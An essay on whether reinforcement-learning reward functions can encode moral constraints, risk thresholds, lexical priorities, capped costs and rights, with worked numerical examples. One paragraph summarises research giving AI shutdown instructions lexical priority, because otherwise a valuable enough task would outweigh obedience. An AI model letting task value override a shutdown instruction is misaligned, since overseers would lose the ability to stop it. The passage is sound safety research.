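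In Emet's view, the reason not to kill comes from the victim's claim against me that I not kill her. Her claim is about what I do, not which outcomes I favour, so I may have to hope for an outcome that I am not allowed to bring about. If that is possible, no ranking of outcomes explains the constraint against killing, even if some ranking fits it.

Portmore gives the fullest reply in *Consequentializing Constraints*, a 2021 draft published in 2023 as *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*. He distinguishes two ways to include a constraint in a moral theory. One is the side-constraint approach, on which no end can justify an act of the prohibited kind. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes an artificial agent designed along these lines. Its reward covers only its mission, such as getting quickly from A to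 B. A formula in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, excludes certain kinds of behaviour, and the agent looks for a policy with a high return among those that satisfy the formula.

Portmore prefers what he calls the teleological approach. In this approach, not killing people is one of the ends an agent ought to have, and the agent must weigh it against the others. An act is permissible if and only if the agent has no alternative whose prospect they ought to prefer. He argues that even believers in side constraints need ends of this kind. Someone who rightly breaks a small promise to save a life should still regret breaking it, and the regret makes sense only if keeping promises was among their ends. He thinks a theory that includes these ends and gives them suitable weights already reaches the right verdicts, so a list of side constraints, each with its own exceptions,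 adds nothing to it.

Portmore replies to Emet that a preference can be the immediate ground of a constraint without being its ultimate ground. On his view, people have value because they can set their own ends, and we therefore owe them respect. Because we owe them respect, we ought to adopt the end of not treating them as mere means, and so we ought generally to prefer outcomes in which we do not treat them that way. Portmore takes the idea of a mere means from Kant and calls his theory Kantsequentialism.

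Portmore uses a test case adapted from Emet. You have given Valentino two doses of a slow poison, and Yasmin has given one dose each to Vladimir and Vasily. You then receive enough antidote to save either Valentino or the other two. If your main concern were not to become a murderer, you would save Valentino. Portmore says you may give priority to saving the larger number, because you have already treated Valentino as a mere means and nothing you do now can change that.

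A reward function can lead the agent to either choice. Suppose each death reduces the reward by 1 and there is an extra penalty of 10. If the penalty is for giving the poison, it is the same whatever the agent does next, so the agent saves two people. If it is for the death of the agent's own victim, the agent saves Valentino. Portmore's reply therefore answers the charge of self-indulgence, provided that the penalty is attached to the act. It is less successful against Emet's other point, because Portmore moves from respect for people to a preference among outcomes, and Emet thinks we have no reason to take that step. The reward function cannot help settle this dispute, because a penalty of 10 is the same number whether it represents the victim's claim or the agent's wish to stay innocent.

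### One violation now or two later

The penalty runs into trouble when refraining now leads to more violations by the same agent. Suppose that breaking the constraint now costs 1. Refraining costs nothing now but leads, t steps later, to a state in which every action counts as two violations. Nothing else is at stake. The return is −1 for breaking the constraint and −2γᵗ for refraining, so the agent breaks it now whenever

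2γᵗ > 1.

When γ = 0.95, the value of 2γᵗ is 1.03 at t = 13 and 0.98 at t = 14, so the agent breaks the constraint now if and only if the later violations are at most 13 steps away. Raising the penalty K for each violation makes no difference, because the agent compares K with 2Kγᵗ and K cancels.

A deontic constraint would forbid the violation whatever the delay t. The agent violates the constraint at short delays and obeys it at long ones only because it discounts later violations. Setting γ below ½ would make it refrain at every delay, but any benefit one step away would then count for less than half as much as the same benefit now. With three later violations, γ would have to be below ⅓.

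It is not obvious that the agent should always refrain. Portmore discusses an example from Lopez and colleagues in which Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house, but can keep either his promise to Mark or his promises to Bill and Frank. Intuitively, he should let Mark down to keep the other two promises, but he should not let Mark down so that David can keep two of David's promises. So for promises it seems right to minimise one's own violations, and the reward function goes wrong only because it discounts later ones. If a step is a day, and Bill and Frank move a fortnight after Mark, the agent helps Mark and lets down the other two.

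Killing seems different. Portmore allows that you might murder one person to prevent enough later murders of your own, but suggests that the number would be in the dozens. If every murder you commit carries the same penalty, and later ones aren't discounted, preventing two is enough. A fixed penalty for each murder therefore doesn't provide the ranking that Portmore's verdict requires, in which a murder now is far worse than a murder later, whenever "now" is. Howard quotes him as saying that some theories may need rankings relative to the time as well as to the agent.

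The example depends on the agent having no way to comply in the later state. If even one action in that state were permissible, the optimal policy would be to refrain now and take that action later. Portmore gives the same advice to someone who will in fact kill two people tomorrow unless they kill one today, but who could refrain on both days. He also doubts that violations an agent cannot avoid are morally comparable to one the agent commits freely.

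A different reward function would imply that the agent should refrain. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* that, for any choice of permissible actions with at least one in each state, some reward function makes optimal exactly the policies that take only permissible actions. For example, the reward can be 0 for permissible actions and −1 for the rest. Conversely, for any reward function, the optimal policies are exactly those that take only permissible actions under some such choice.

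So we can give −1 for breaking the constraint now, 0 for refraining, and 0 for every action in the later state. The agent then refrains at any value of t. But the total reward no longer reflects the number of violations, since the two later ones carry no penalty. Like the reward of 1 for each required act, this reward function matches the verdicts because we wrote them into it.

### Two claimants

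For some norms, no reward function can even restate the verdicts. Suppose an official decides two claims, one after the other, that are alike in every relevant way. The official must treat the claimants alike, so granting both claims or refusing both is permissible, but granting one and refusing the other is wrong. This norm satisfies Brown's conditions, because we can rank the two outcomes with equal treatment as tied for first and the two with unequal treatment as tied below them.

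A reward function is Markov if the reward depends only on the present state and action, or also on the next state, but not on anything earlier. Let r₁ be the reward for the first decision and r₂ the reward for the second. The four policies have these returns:

| First claim | Second claim | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | r₁(grant) + γr₂(grant) |
| Refuse | Refuse | r₁(refuse) + γr₂(refuse) |
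| Grant | Refuse | r₁(grant) + γr₂(refuse) |
| Refuse | Grant | r₁(refuse) + γr₂(grant) |

The first two returns contain the same four terms as the last two, so the two pairs have the same total. Suppose both policies of equal treatment are optimal, with a return of M each. Then the returns of the two policies of unequal treatment also add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, the highest return, so both equal M. Therefore, any Markov reward function that makes the two right policies optimal also makes the two wrong ones optimal.

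Requiring only that both right policies have higher returns than both wrong ones does not help, because the right pair would then have a larger total return than the wrong pair.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves the same result for a task with two states and two actions, in which an agent must take a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns this task into the norm about claimants. The paper shows that no choice of discount factor or transition probabilities makes the task expressible. Another of its examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Each step is permissible by itself, so a Markov reward function that allows all four directions also allows the agent to change direction.

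Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues randomly drew sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to check whether a suitable reward function existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such function, and the proportion without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task may have a reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A moral principle that is supposed to hold in all circumstances may therefore be impossible to express as a single reward function.

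Rewarding the official for each claim granted makes granting both the only optimal policy, and an official who follows it treats the claimants alike. That might satisfy an engineer, but the reward function then implies that refusing both is wrong, which the norm does not.

A norm of granting at least one of two claims has a similar problem. With a reward of 1 for each grant and γ = 0.9, the returns are 1.9 for granting both, 1 for granting only the first, 0.9 for granting only the second and 0 for granting neither. All three permissible policies rank above the wrong one, but only granting both is optimal, so an agent that maximizes return has to grant both claims when the norm requires only one. Abel and colleagues prove that no Markov reward function makes exactly the three permissible policies optimal.

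The natural reply is to include the past in the state. We can split the state in which the official considers the second claim into two, one where the first claim succeeded and one where it failed. A reward of −1 for deciding the second claim differently from the first, and 0 for everything else, then makes only equal treatment optimal. The reply works for this norm, and it seems a fair way to describe the case, since what happened to the first claimant is morally relevant to the second.

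Recording the past creates two problems, however. The number of possible histories grows quickly, which is partly why Abel and colleagues keep the states fixed. A complete record of just twenty decisions to grant or refuse can take more than a million forms. Recording the past also makes the reward function harder to identify from behaviour. Cao and colleagues prove that a partly random agent's behaviour leaves one number undetermined for each state, so every state we add to make a norm expressible adds another unknown.

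Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, keeps the original states and uses more than one reward function. His argument can be shown by drawing the official's four policies as the corners of a square, with the first decision on one axis and the second on the other. The two right policies are at opposite corners, and so are the two wrong ones. Setting a minimum return for a single reward function amounts to drawing a straight line across the square and accepting the policies on one side, and no straight line separates the two right policies from the two wrong ones.

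Two reward functions, each with a minimum return, can rule out unequal treatment. Suppose the first gives 1 for granting the first claim and −1/γ for granting the second, the second reverses the signs, and the official must have a return of at least 0 on both. Treating the claimants equally gives a return of 0 on both, but granting only one claim gives −1 on one of them and so fails. Miura proves that some set of reward functions with minimum returns can separate any acceptable policies from any unacceptable ones, provided that none of the policies involves chance and no acceptable policy leads to the same behaviour as an unacceptable one. In this example, an official who tosses a coin for each claimant also passes, because both expected returns are 0, even though only one claimant succeeds half the time.

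## What happens to a prohibition under risk, or when it limits a total?

A large enough penalty keeps an agent from killing as long as the agent knows which acts kill. But agents often don't know this. Surgeons, drivers and police officers choose among acts that each have some chance of killing someone, and a reward function multiplies that chance by the penalty.

Suppose that killing an innocent person carries a penalty of 10,000, and that an act brings a certain benefit B but kills an innocent person with probability p. Its expected reward is

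B − 10,000p,

so the agent prefers the act to doing nothing whenever p is below B/10,000. If the benefit is 100, the agent accepts any risk below 1%. If it is 1,000, the agent accepts any risk below 10%, and for a benefit above 10,000 the agent will kill for certain. A higher penalty moves these limits but doesn't remove them.

Rewards are real numbers, so a reward function can't contain an infinite penalty for killing. Such a penalty would be of little use anyway, because any positive chance of killing would make an act's expected reward minus infinity, which would rule out driving to work. If every available act carried some chance of killing, they would all score the same, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a one-in-a-billion risk to a certain killing. A prohibition that covered only acts certain to kill would forbid almost nothing, because the outcome of an act is hardly ever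 certain.

Someone who believes in a deontic constraint may therefore want a threshold. For example, an act might be wrong whatever its benefit if its chance of killing an innocent person is above 1%, while a large enough benefit could justify it if the chance is below 1%. No fixed penalty for killing can produce this threshold if benefits have no upper limit, because forbidding a 2% risk in every case would require a penalty more than 50 times as large as any possible benefit.

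In a single finite MDP benefits do have an upper limit, so a penalty can imitate the threshold there, as the penalty of 10,000 does when no benefit exceeds 100. One could also penalise every act whose chance of killing is above 1%, instead of penalising the death itself. But that chance depends on the environment. When a road ices over, the chance of killing someone by driving at the usual speed may rise from 0.5% to 2%. Skalse and Abate call rewards that depend on the transition probabilities in this way "modal". They prove that in any one environment some ordinary reward function ranks all policies as the modal one does, but no ordinary reward function does so in every environment unless the dependence on the probabilities makes no real difference to the ranking. With an ordinary reward function, someone would therefore have to revise the penalties whenever the weather changed the risks.

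Making the agent more cautious in general doesn't help either. Someone who prefers a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing is averse to risk, and economists model this by replacing each value with a function of it that flattens out as the value grows. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward function can't do this if γ is at least ½ and every sequence of states and actions counts as possible. Under those conditions, two reward functions that rank all sequences alike have returns that differ only in their unit and zero point. They therefore also rank all gambles alike, so we can't change the agent's attitude to risk without changing how it ranks the sequences themselves.

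### Two small risks

Jackson and Smith (2006) raise a separate problem for thresholds in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Nobody is certain whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Suppose we may shoot a deliberate killer but not an innocent person, and the threshold is a 1% chance of innocence. If this skier has a 0.6% chance of being innocent, we may shoot.

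Now add a second skier on another slope, who threatens ten other people and also has a 0.6% chance of being innocent. We may shoot this one too. But if the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is

1 − 0.994² ≈ 0.012,

or about 1.2%. Taken as a single act, shooting both is over the threshold. So we may shoot the first skier, and we may shoot the second, but we may not shoot both.

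An agent that maximises expected reward has no such difficulty. Suppose each shot brings a benefit of 100 and has a 0.6% chance of killing an innocent person, which carries a penalty of 10,000. Each shot is then worth 100 − 60 = 40, and the two together are worth 80, whether we count them as one act or two. Reward functions have this advantage because they set no threshold between permitted and forbidden risks.

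In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend the line by arguing that constraints protect individual persons. Each skier has a claim not to be shot unless he is almost certainly an attacker, and each shot respects that claim. No one person bears the combined risk of 1.2%, so they think it is a mistake to add the two risks together.

This seems right about two skiers, but it is harder to accept when there are many. With a thousand skiers at 0.6% each, we should expect to kill about six innocent people, and the chance of killing at least one is 99.8%, yet the individualist view still permits every shot. Perhaps that is acceptable. Criminal courts convict a defendant only when guilt is close to certain, and everyone knows that over many thousands of trials they will convict some innocent people.

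Two risks to the same person are harder to handle. If a factory exposes its neighbour to a 0.6% risk of death this year and again next year, her total risk is about 1.2%, and her claim is presumably about that total. If so, whether the factory may operate in the second year depends on the risk it imposed in the first, so the agent must keep a record of the risks it has already imposed on each person. A Markov reward function can depend on that record only if the state includes it.

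### Lexical priority

Bowling and colleagues place five conditions on a goal with a reward function. An absolute prohibition on killing breaks one of them, continuity, because no gamble between a harmless benefit and a killing is exactly as good as no change.

A risk threshold doesn't avoid the problem. If an act with a large benefit is better than no change at any risk up to 1% and worse at any higher risk, again no gamble is exactly as good as no change. Making every such act exactly as good as no change at a 1% risk would restore continuity but violate independence, because a 1% risk with a benefit of 100 would then be exactly as good as a 1% risk with a benefit of 1,000.

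Preferences without continuity can still be represented by several numbers in order of priority. For example, an agent might give each act two numbers, its chance of killing and its expected benefit. The agent compares the chances first, and compares the benefits only if the chances are equal. Such preferences are called lexicographic because words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, by their second letter only if their first letters match.

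One can also write a prohibition using infinitely large values. The real numbers are Archimedean: any positive number, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other. In a non-Archimedean system, killing can carry a penalty of ω, a quantity greater than every real number. An act with a real benefit B and a positive real probability p of killing then has an expected value of B − pω, which is negative however large B is and however small p is. This improves on a penalty of minus infinity because 0.01ω is still less than 0.02ω, so the agent can choose the smaller of two risks.

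Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward function can reproduce a lexicographic ranking of policies, except in degenerate cases, such as when the two objectives always agree. Suppose an agent decides whether to kill someone for no gain and, separately, whether to collect a benefit of 100. The first policy is to do neither. The second is to collect the benefit and kill with probability q. A lexicographic ranking that puts not killing first ranks the first policy higher for every q above zero. With a penalty of K for killing, the second policy has an expected reward of 100 − qK, which is higher than the first policy's reward of 0 whenever q is below 100/K. So for any finite K, the reward function ranks the two policies incorrectly for some values of q.

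With any positive penalty, the best policy is still to collect and never kill. Skalse and Abate care about the entire ranking because, in complex environments, a learning algorithm rarely finds the best policy and has to choose among flawed ones. People arguably have to choose among flawed policies too.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) apply lexicographic values to artificial agents in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They want an agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the instruction, and otherwise does its task well. If the agent adds the value of obeying to the value of the task, a valuable enough task will outweigh obedience. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction lexical priority over everything else the agent is doing, and note that many ethical theories contain such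 priorities.

Lexical priority has a well-known problem in risky situations. Suppose a bus company can choose between two routes, and the chance of killing a pedestrian is one in a billion lower on one of them. An agent that gives lexical priority to not killing must take the safer route, even if it makes every passenger an hour late. Two acts almost never carry exactly the same chance of killing, so other benefits almost never affect the choice. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) uses the name "decision-theoretic critique" for the objection that anyone who accepts lexical priorities will be led to unacceptable decisions of this sort, but argues that theories with lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance.

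Lazar and Lee-Stronach also defend absolutism, in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), and they do so with orthodox expected utility theory, which includes continuity. The orthodox theory allows, for example, a ceiling on the total value of lesser goods. Let the value of sparing n people a headache be

100 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

The first headache counts for 0.1 and each later one for slightly less, and the total never reaches 100. If a death counts for 10,000, preventing headaches can never justify causing a death, or even a risk of death above 1%, but preventing enough of them can justify a very small risk. That is close to what many people think. But it is hard to explain why the millionth headache, which hurts as much as the first, should matter so much less. The ceiling also makes the value of preventing one headache depend on how many the agent has already prevented, so the state must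 again include a record of the past.

Another way to soften lexical priority is to ignore very small chances. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that this makes decisions depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose we ignore anything with a probability below 1%, and a bridge has a 1.2% chance of collapsing today. We would count the risk if we listed the collapse as one possibility, but ignore it if we listed a morning collapse and an afternoon collapse separately, at 0.6% each. This is the same problem as in the case of the two skiers, except that the risk is divided between times of day instead of people, and appealing to individual claims doesn't help here.

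### A cap on the expected total

All these rules judge acts one at a time. A constrained MDP limits the total instead. Besides the reward it has one or more costs, each with a cap, and the agent solves

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ b,

where the c's are the costs at successive steps and b is the cap. Let killing an innocent person cost 1, let b be 0.01, and ignore discounting. Each skier's shooting adds 0.006 to the expected total, so the agent may shoot one skier but not both. The cap gives the same answer whether we count one act or two, because it always covers the whole policy.

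The agent could do slightly better by shooting the second skier with probability ⅔, which brings the expected total to exactly 0.01. A cap of this kind permits killing for any reason, as long as the expected total stays within the limit. For example, an agent could roll a hundred-sided die and deliberately kill someone for profit if it shows a 1, because the expected number of killings would still be 0.01. A deontic constraint forbids the killing whatever the die shows.

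*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a cap "hard" if it is set at the lowest possible cost, usually zero, and "soft" if it is set higher. A hard cap on killing rules out the die, but it also rules out every other risk of killing, as an infinite penalty would.

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) uses a two-state example to show why a cap is not equivalent to a penalty. An agent in the left state can stay for a reward of 0 or cross to the right state for a reward of 1. An agent in the right state can only stay there, for a reward of 1. Only the first step counts. A second reward function is the same except that crossing earns −1, and the agent must keep its expected total under this second function at zero or above.

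Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, and let p be its probability of staying when it is there. The expected totals are

first reward: 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75p

second reward: −0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 0.75p − 0.5

The first falls as p rises, and the second is at least zero only if p is at least ⅔, so the best policy is to stay with probability exactly ⅔. In effect, the condition caps the overall chance of crossing at 0.25.

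| Policy on the left | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always cross | 1 | −0.5 (breaks the condition) |
| Stay with probability ⅔ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 |

No single reward function has this policy as its only optimum. An agent that randomises gets a weighted average of the rewards for staying and crossing, so it does best by always choosing the one with the higher reward, and if the rewards are equal, every value of p is optimal. Merging the two reward functions by adding λ times the second to the first makes crossing worth 1 − λ and staying worth 0. At λ = 1 the agent is indifferent, so the right policy is optimal, but so is always crossing, which breaks the condition. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right λ solves the problem, and concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for anyone whose problem includes conditions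 like this one.

The best value of p depends on the chance of starting on the left. If that chance is 0.5 or less, the agent should always cross. If it is 0.75, the agent should cross one time in three, and if the agent always starts on the left, it should never cross. So an agent on the left that knows all the facts about its situation can't tell whether it may cross without knowing how likely it was to start somewhere else, and moral verdicts don't usually depend on that.

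Randomising is also hard to defend to the people affected, as Szepesvári says about a website that rolls dice to decide what each customer sees. But policies without randomness can be much worse, and finding out whether any of them meets the conditions can be very hard. He shows that this is at least as hard as deciding whether a road network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once, a problem with no known efficient general solution.

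*Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, by Zahavy and colleagues (2021), confirms that no fixed reward function can express constrained MDPs in general. The paper recasts the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the rewards in response. This lets engineers solve constrained problems with ordinary reward-maximising methods. But because the reward changes whenever the agent adapts to it, it is a poor candidate for the moral principle that the agent follows.

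Makarova and Abbas designed an agent with its mission in the reward and its norms in a separate formula, which sets a probability threshold for the whole policy. A typical norm requires a probability of at least 0.85 that the agent reaches its goal without first entering a hazard. The algorithm starts from a policy that satisfies the norm, then goes through the states and switches actions whenever this raises the return and keeps the probability high enough. They consider only policies without randomness, so neither the die nor the ⅔ can arise.

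They can guarantee only a local optimum, a policy that no permissible change in a single state would improve. In a grid world with six states, the algorithm stopped at a suboptimal policy for the hazard norm. Adding some random exploration helped, but even the best setting found the optimal policy in only 42 of 100 runs. To explain the threshold of 0.85, they say that engineers often derive such figures from component failure rates and from what is acceptable in the intended use. A moral philosopher who wants to defend a threshold of 1% has no failure rates to derive it from.

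### Inferring rewards from an agent under a cap

A cap also makes it harder to infer the reward function from behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) study this in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their first example has one state, two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and a partly random agent of the kind Cao and colleagues assume, with λ = 1. To give the example moral content, suppose the first action is helping a stranger, the second is helping a friend, and the agent thinks it wrong to help the friend more than three times in four.

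Without the cap, the agent would help the friend with probability e²/(1 + e²), or about 0.88. The cap holds this at 0.75. An observer who doesn't know about the cap applies the usual formula and infers that the rewards differ by

log(0.75/0.25) = log 3 ≈ 1.10,

when the true difference is 2. As long as the cap is in place, the mistake makes no difference to the observer's predictions. If the agent comes to think that the cap was a mistake and drops it, the observer still predicts 0.75, but the agent now helps the friend with probability 0.88. What looked like a mild preference for friends was a strong one that the agent was holding back.

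An observer who knows about the cap avoids this mistake but still can't infer that the difference is 2. Any difference of 1.10 or more, even 2,000, would lead to the same behaviour, because the agent would help the friend as often as the cap allows. A cap of 0.9 would not affect the agent, so the observer could infer the difference of 2 exactly.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this holds generally. Without caps, the reward functions that fit this kind of agent differ only by potential shaping. For each cap the agent has reached, we can also add any positive multiple of the capped cost to the reward without changing the behaviour. The observer can therefore put a lower bound on how strongly the agent is drawn to the costly acts, but no upper bound.

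They also show that the result without caps depends on the form of the randomness. The entropy bonus guarantees that the agent sometimes takes each action. With another common bonus, which penalises the sum of the squared probabilities, the same uncapped agent always helps the friend, so the observer learns only that the difference is at least 1. The probability of an action can't go below zero, so an action the agent never takes has the same effect as a cap the agent has reached.

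The partly random agent escapes Szepesvári's problem. It has only one optimal policy, which is already random, so some reward function without a cap reproduces its capped behaviour exactly. In the example, a penalty of 0.90 for helping the friend reduces the difference from 2 to 1.10 and has the same effect as the cap. But the right penalty depends on the cap and the environment, so the same penalty will usually be wrong when either changes.

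Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study when reward functions inferred from an agent's behaviour can predict what it will do in new settings. They consider all possible levels of the caps and all small changes in the transition probabilities. They prove that the inferred reward functions predict the agent's behaviour correctly in all these settings if and only if they match the true one up to a constant added to every reward. Behaviour in one setting never determines the reward function that closely if there is more than one state and no restriction on what the reward function may be.

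Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features can solve the problem, but only if no nonzero weighted sum of those features could also arise from potential shaping, the capped costs or a combination of the two. This condition fails if a capped cost is itself one of the features. This would be common in ethics, since a person who sets a limit on the harm they may do will normally also count harm as a reason against an act below the limit.

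### Inferring the prohibition

So far the observer has known which quantity was capped. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning, surveyed by Liu and colleagues, tries to infer the limits themselves, usually assuming that the reward function is known. In a simple version, an algorithm computes the best route to a goal on a map and compares it with the expert's route. If the best route crosses a region that the expert avoided, the algorithm marks that region as forbidden and computes a new route, repeating this until its route matches the expert's.

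Here too, many sets of prohibitions fit the same behaviour. Forbidding everything the expert didn't do always fits, much as a reward function of zero fits any behaviour. Researchers therefore often look for the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the behaviour. This is sensible for a robot, but it isn't evidence that the expert had so few prohibitions. For example, someone who has never been tempted to steal may still believe that stealing is wrong, even though their behaviour can be explained without that prohibition.

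Liu and colleagues give an example in which a prohibition and a penalty fit the same behaviour but lead to different predictions. The shortest route to a goal is worth 10 and passes through a state that the second shortest route avoids. The second route is worth 9, and an expert always takes it. An observer could infer that the state is forbidden, or that entering it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which reduces the value of the shortest route to 8.5. If the value of the second route then falls to 8, an agent that treats the state as forbidden still takes that route, while an agent with the penalty takes the shortest one.

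Watching the expert under the new conditions could therefore rule out some penalties, but it couldn't prove that the prohibition is absolute. If the expert still avoids the state, the penalty is not 1.5, but it could be 5. However bad the observer makes the second route, a large enough finite penalty would explain why the expert takes it. But if the expert enters the state even once, knowingly and not by mistake, the expert can't have had an absolute prohibition on entering it.

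If the observer knows neither the reward function nor the limits, the two ambiguities combine. An expert who never drives down a certain street may dislike it or believe it is closed to traffic, and infinitely many mixtures of the two would explain the behaviour. The methods that Liu and colleagues review get a definite answer by adding assumptions. Liu and Zhu's method assumes that rewards and costs are both weighted sums of known features, and can then find a unique cost function for each candidate reward function. Jang and colleagues' method fixes in advance which features belong to the task and assigns whatever those features can't explain to the constraint.

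In the Pac-Man experiment that Knoks and Slavkovik describe, Jang and colleagues' method would separate the prohibition on eating ghosts from the game's aims, but only because someone had already decided which features belonged to the game.

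## Can a reward function represent a right?

Many prohibitions hold because somebody has a right. If Ann owns a bicycle, Ben must not ride it without her permission. He owes this duty to Ann, so she can release him from it by saying yes. If he takes the bicycle anyway, he wrongs her, and he should apologise and pay for any damage. Other duties are not owed to any specific person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) gives the example of affluent people's duty to give to charity. Someone who gives nothing may act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular.

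### Hohfeld's four elements

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, who died in 1918, broke rights down into four elements. Owning a bicycle involves all of them.

| Element | Meaning | Ann's bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone else has a duty to the holder | Ben has a duty to Ann not to ride it |
| Liberty (or "privilege") | The holder has no duty not to do something | Ann may ride it |
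| Power | The holder can change someone's claims, liberties, powers or immunities | Ann can lend the bicycle or sell it |
| Immunity | Someone else lacks the power to change the holder's position | Ann's neighbour can't give Ben permission |

A reward function can represent Ann's right that Ben not ride her bicycle without her consent, provided the state records whether she has consented. If Ben is the agent and receives 5 for riding with her consent, −10 for riding without it, and 0 for leaving the bicycle alone, he rides only if she has consented.

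Liberties are more easily lost when rewards change. Ann may ride her bicycle or leave it in the shed, so a reward function that represents morality must make both optimal, which requires exactly equal returns. If it also adds a reward of 1 for an enjoyable ride, riding becomes the only optimal act, and her liberty becomes a duty to ride.

Powers and immunities belong to the part of the Markov decision process (MDP) that determines how one state leads to another, not to the reward function. Ann's yes changes the state from "no consent" to "consent", but her neighbour's yes doesn't. To specify these transitions, the modeller must already know whose yes counts as consent, and whether Ann's counts if she is drunk or afraid of Ben. An observer can measure how often a search drains a robot's battery, but can't find out by watching whether a frightened yes cancels a claim. Inverse reinforcement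 learning (IRL) normally takes the states as given and the transition probabilities as known or measurable, so applying IRL to rights would require assuming part of the morality it was supposed to infer.

Recording consent also gives the agent a reason to obtain it. Suppose Ann agrees half the time if Ben asks once, and nine times in ten if he pesters her. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward is ½ × 5 = 2.5 for asking once and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for pestering, so Ben pesters her. The designer could record how Ben obtained consent and penalise pestering, but would have to anticipate every other improper way of obtaining it.

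### Who was wronged?

Suppose Ben promises Ann that he will look after her father's garden, and then neglects it. He may have wronged Ann, her father, or both. A penalty of 10 for neglecting the garden fits all three possibilities.

The views do differ on what should happen next, because they differ on who can release Ben from the promise and who is owed an apology. A larger set of states can represent these differences. For instance, the state could record that Ben has neglected the garden, and the reward function could penalise him every day until he apologises to Ann. But the same rewards would also fit a principle on which he wronged nobody and apologies are merely a useful custom.

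A reward function may not capture philosophers' main disagreement about what rights are for. Will theorists think a right gives its holder control over someone else's duty, while interest theorists think it serves the holder's interests. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the will theory implies that infants have no rights, because they can't exercise control over anyone's duties. A will theorist can still hold that torturing an infant is terribly wrong, and so can give it the same penalty as an interest theorist who thinks it violates the infant's right.

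In Judith Thomson's example, a starving man, John, eats a pie that you left on your window sill. He acts permissibly, but he should still apologise and, if he can, compensate you. Thomson says that he has "infringed" your right without violating it. Her opponents, the specificationists, think that your right to the pie never applied against starving people. She objects that they can't explain why John should apologise, since on their view he hasn't infringed any right of yours.

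We can give John a reward of 100 for surviving and −2 for each day he hasn't paid you. He then eats the pie and pays for it as soon as he can. But he would do the same if the pie had been for sale on credit, and then he would have nothing to apologise for. Adding a reward for apologising would make him apologise, but it wouldn't make clearer what he was apologising for.

In *Consequentialism, Agent-Relativity, and Moral Side-Constraints*, Eric Mack raises an objection similar to Emet's against extra penalties on one's own killings. Such a penalty might explain why an agent is squeamish about killing a bystander, but Mack thinks it doesn't explain why the killing would wrong the bystander.

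One could keep a separate reward function for each person, so that taking Ann's bicycle lowers the reward by 10 in Ann's function and by nothing in anyone else's. This would record who was wronged. But an agent that maximises one number has to combine the functions, and the total alone can't be used to work out whose reward fell.

### Rights as limits and rights as goals

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) begins with the claim that individuals have rights. He argues for this claim in his third chapter, as the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights* (2022) points out in reply to critics who think he simply assumes it. His argument is that each person has only one life, and there is no larger social being that gains when one person is sacrificed for others.

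In one of Nozick's cases, a mob will kill and burn its way through a town unless someone punishes a man known to be innocent. Under a "utilitarianism of rights", an official should punish him. Suppose punishing him is one violation and the mob would commit ten. A reward function that gives −1 for each violation, whoever commits it, then gives −1 for punishing him and −10 for refusing. If rights are side constraints, as Nozick thinks, the official must not punish him. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* interprets Nozick's rights as duties owed to the people who hold the rights, which helps to explain this verdict. The townspeople have claims against the mob not to be attacked. The official would break no duty of that kind to them by refusing to punish the innocent man, but would break a duty to him by punishing him.

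Amartya Sen proposed an intermediate view in "Rights and Agency" (1982). His example is Ali, a shopkeeper whom a racist gang plans to beat up at a lonely spot. Ali's friend Donna can warn him only by breaking into Charles's room to find out where Ali has gone. If Charles's right to privacy is a strict limit, she must not go in. Nozick left open whether rights give way in catastrophes, but one beating is hardly the kind of catastrophe he had in mind.

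Sen therefore counts the fulfilment and violation of rights among the things that make outcomes better or worse. Unlike a utilitarianism of rights, his "goal rights system" can also include other goals, such as welfare, and can let the evaluation depend on who is acting. Donna may then judge the beating far worse than the break-in and decide to break in. This system is much closer to a reward function, with, say, −3 for the break-in and −50 for the beating. It also faces the same objection as any finite penalty, because a large enough benefit to other people would justify violating almost any right.

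An advantage of treating rights as goals is that a goal can cover more than non-interference. Gotoh, in *A Coherent Goals-Rights System in the Light of Political Liberalism*, emphasises that people differ greatly in how far they can exercise the rights they have. If a polling station has only stairs, perhaps nobody is interfering with a wheelchair user's right to vote, but a system that measures how far rights are fulfilled can still count the stairs as a failure.

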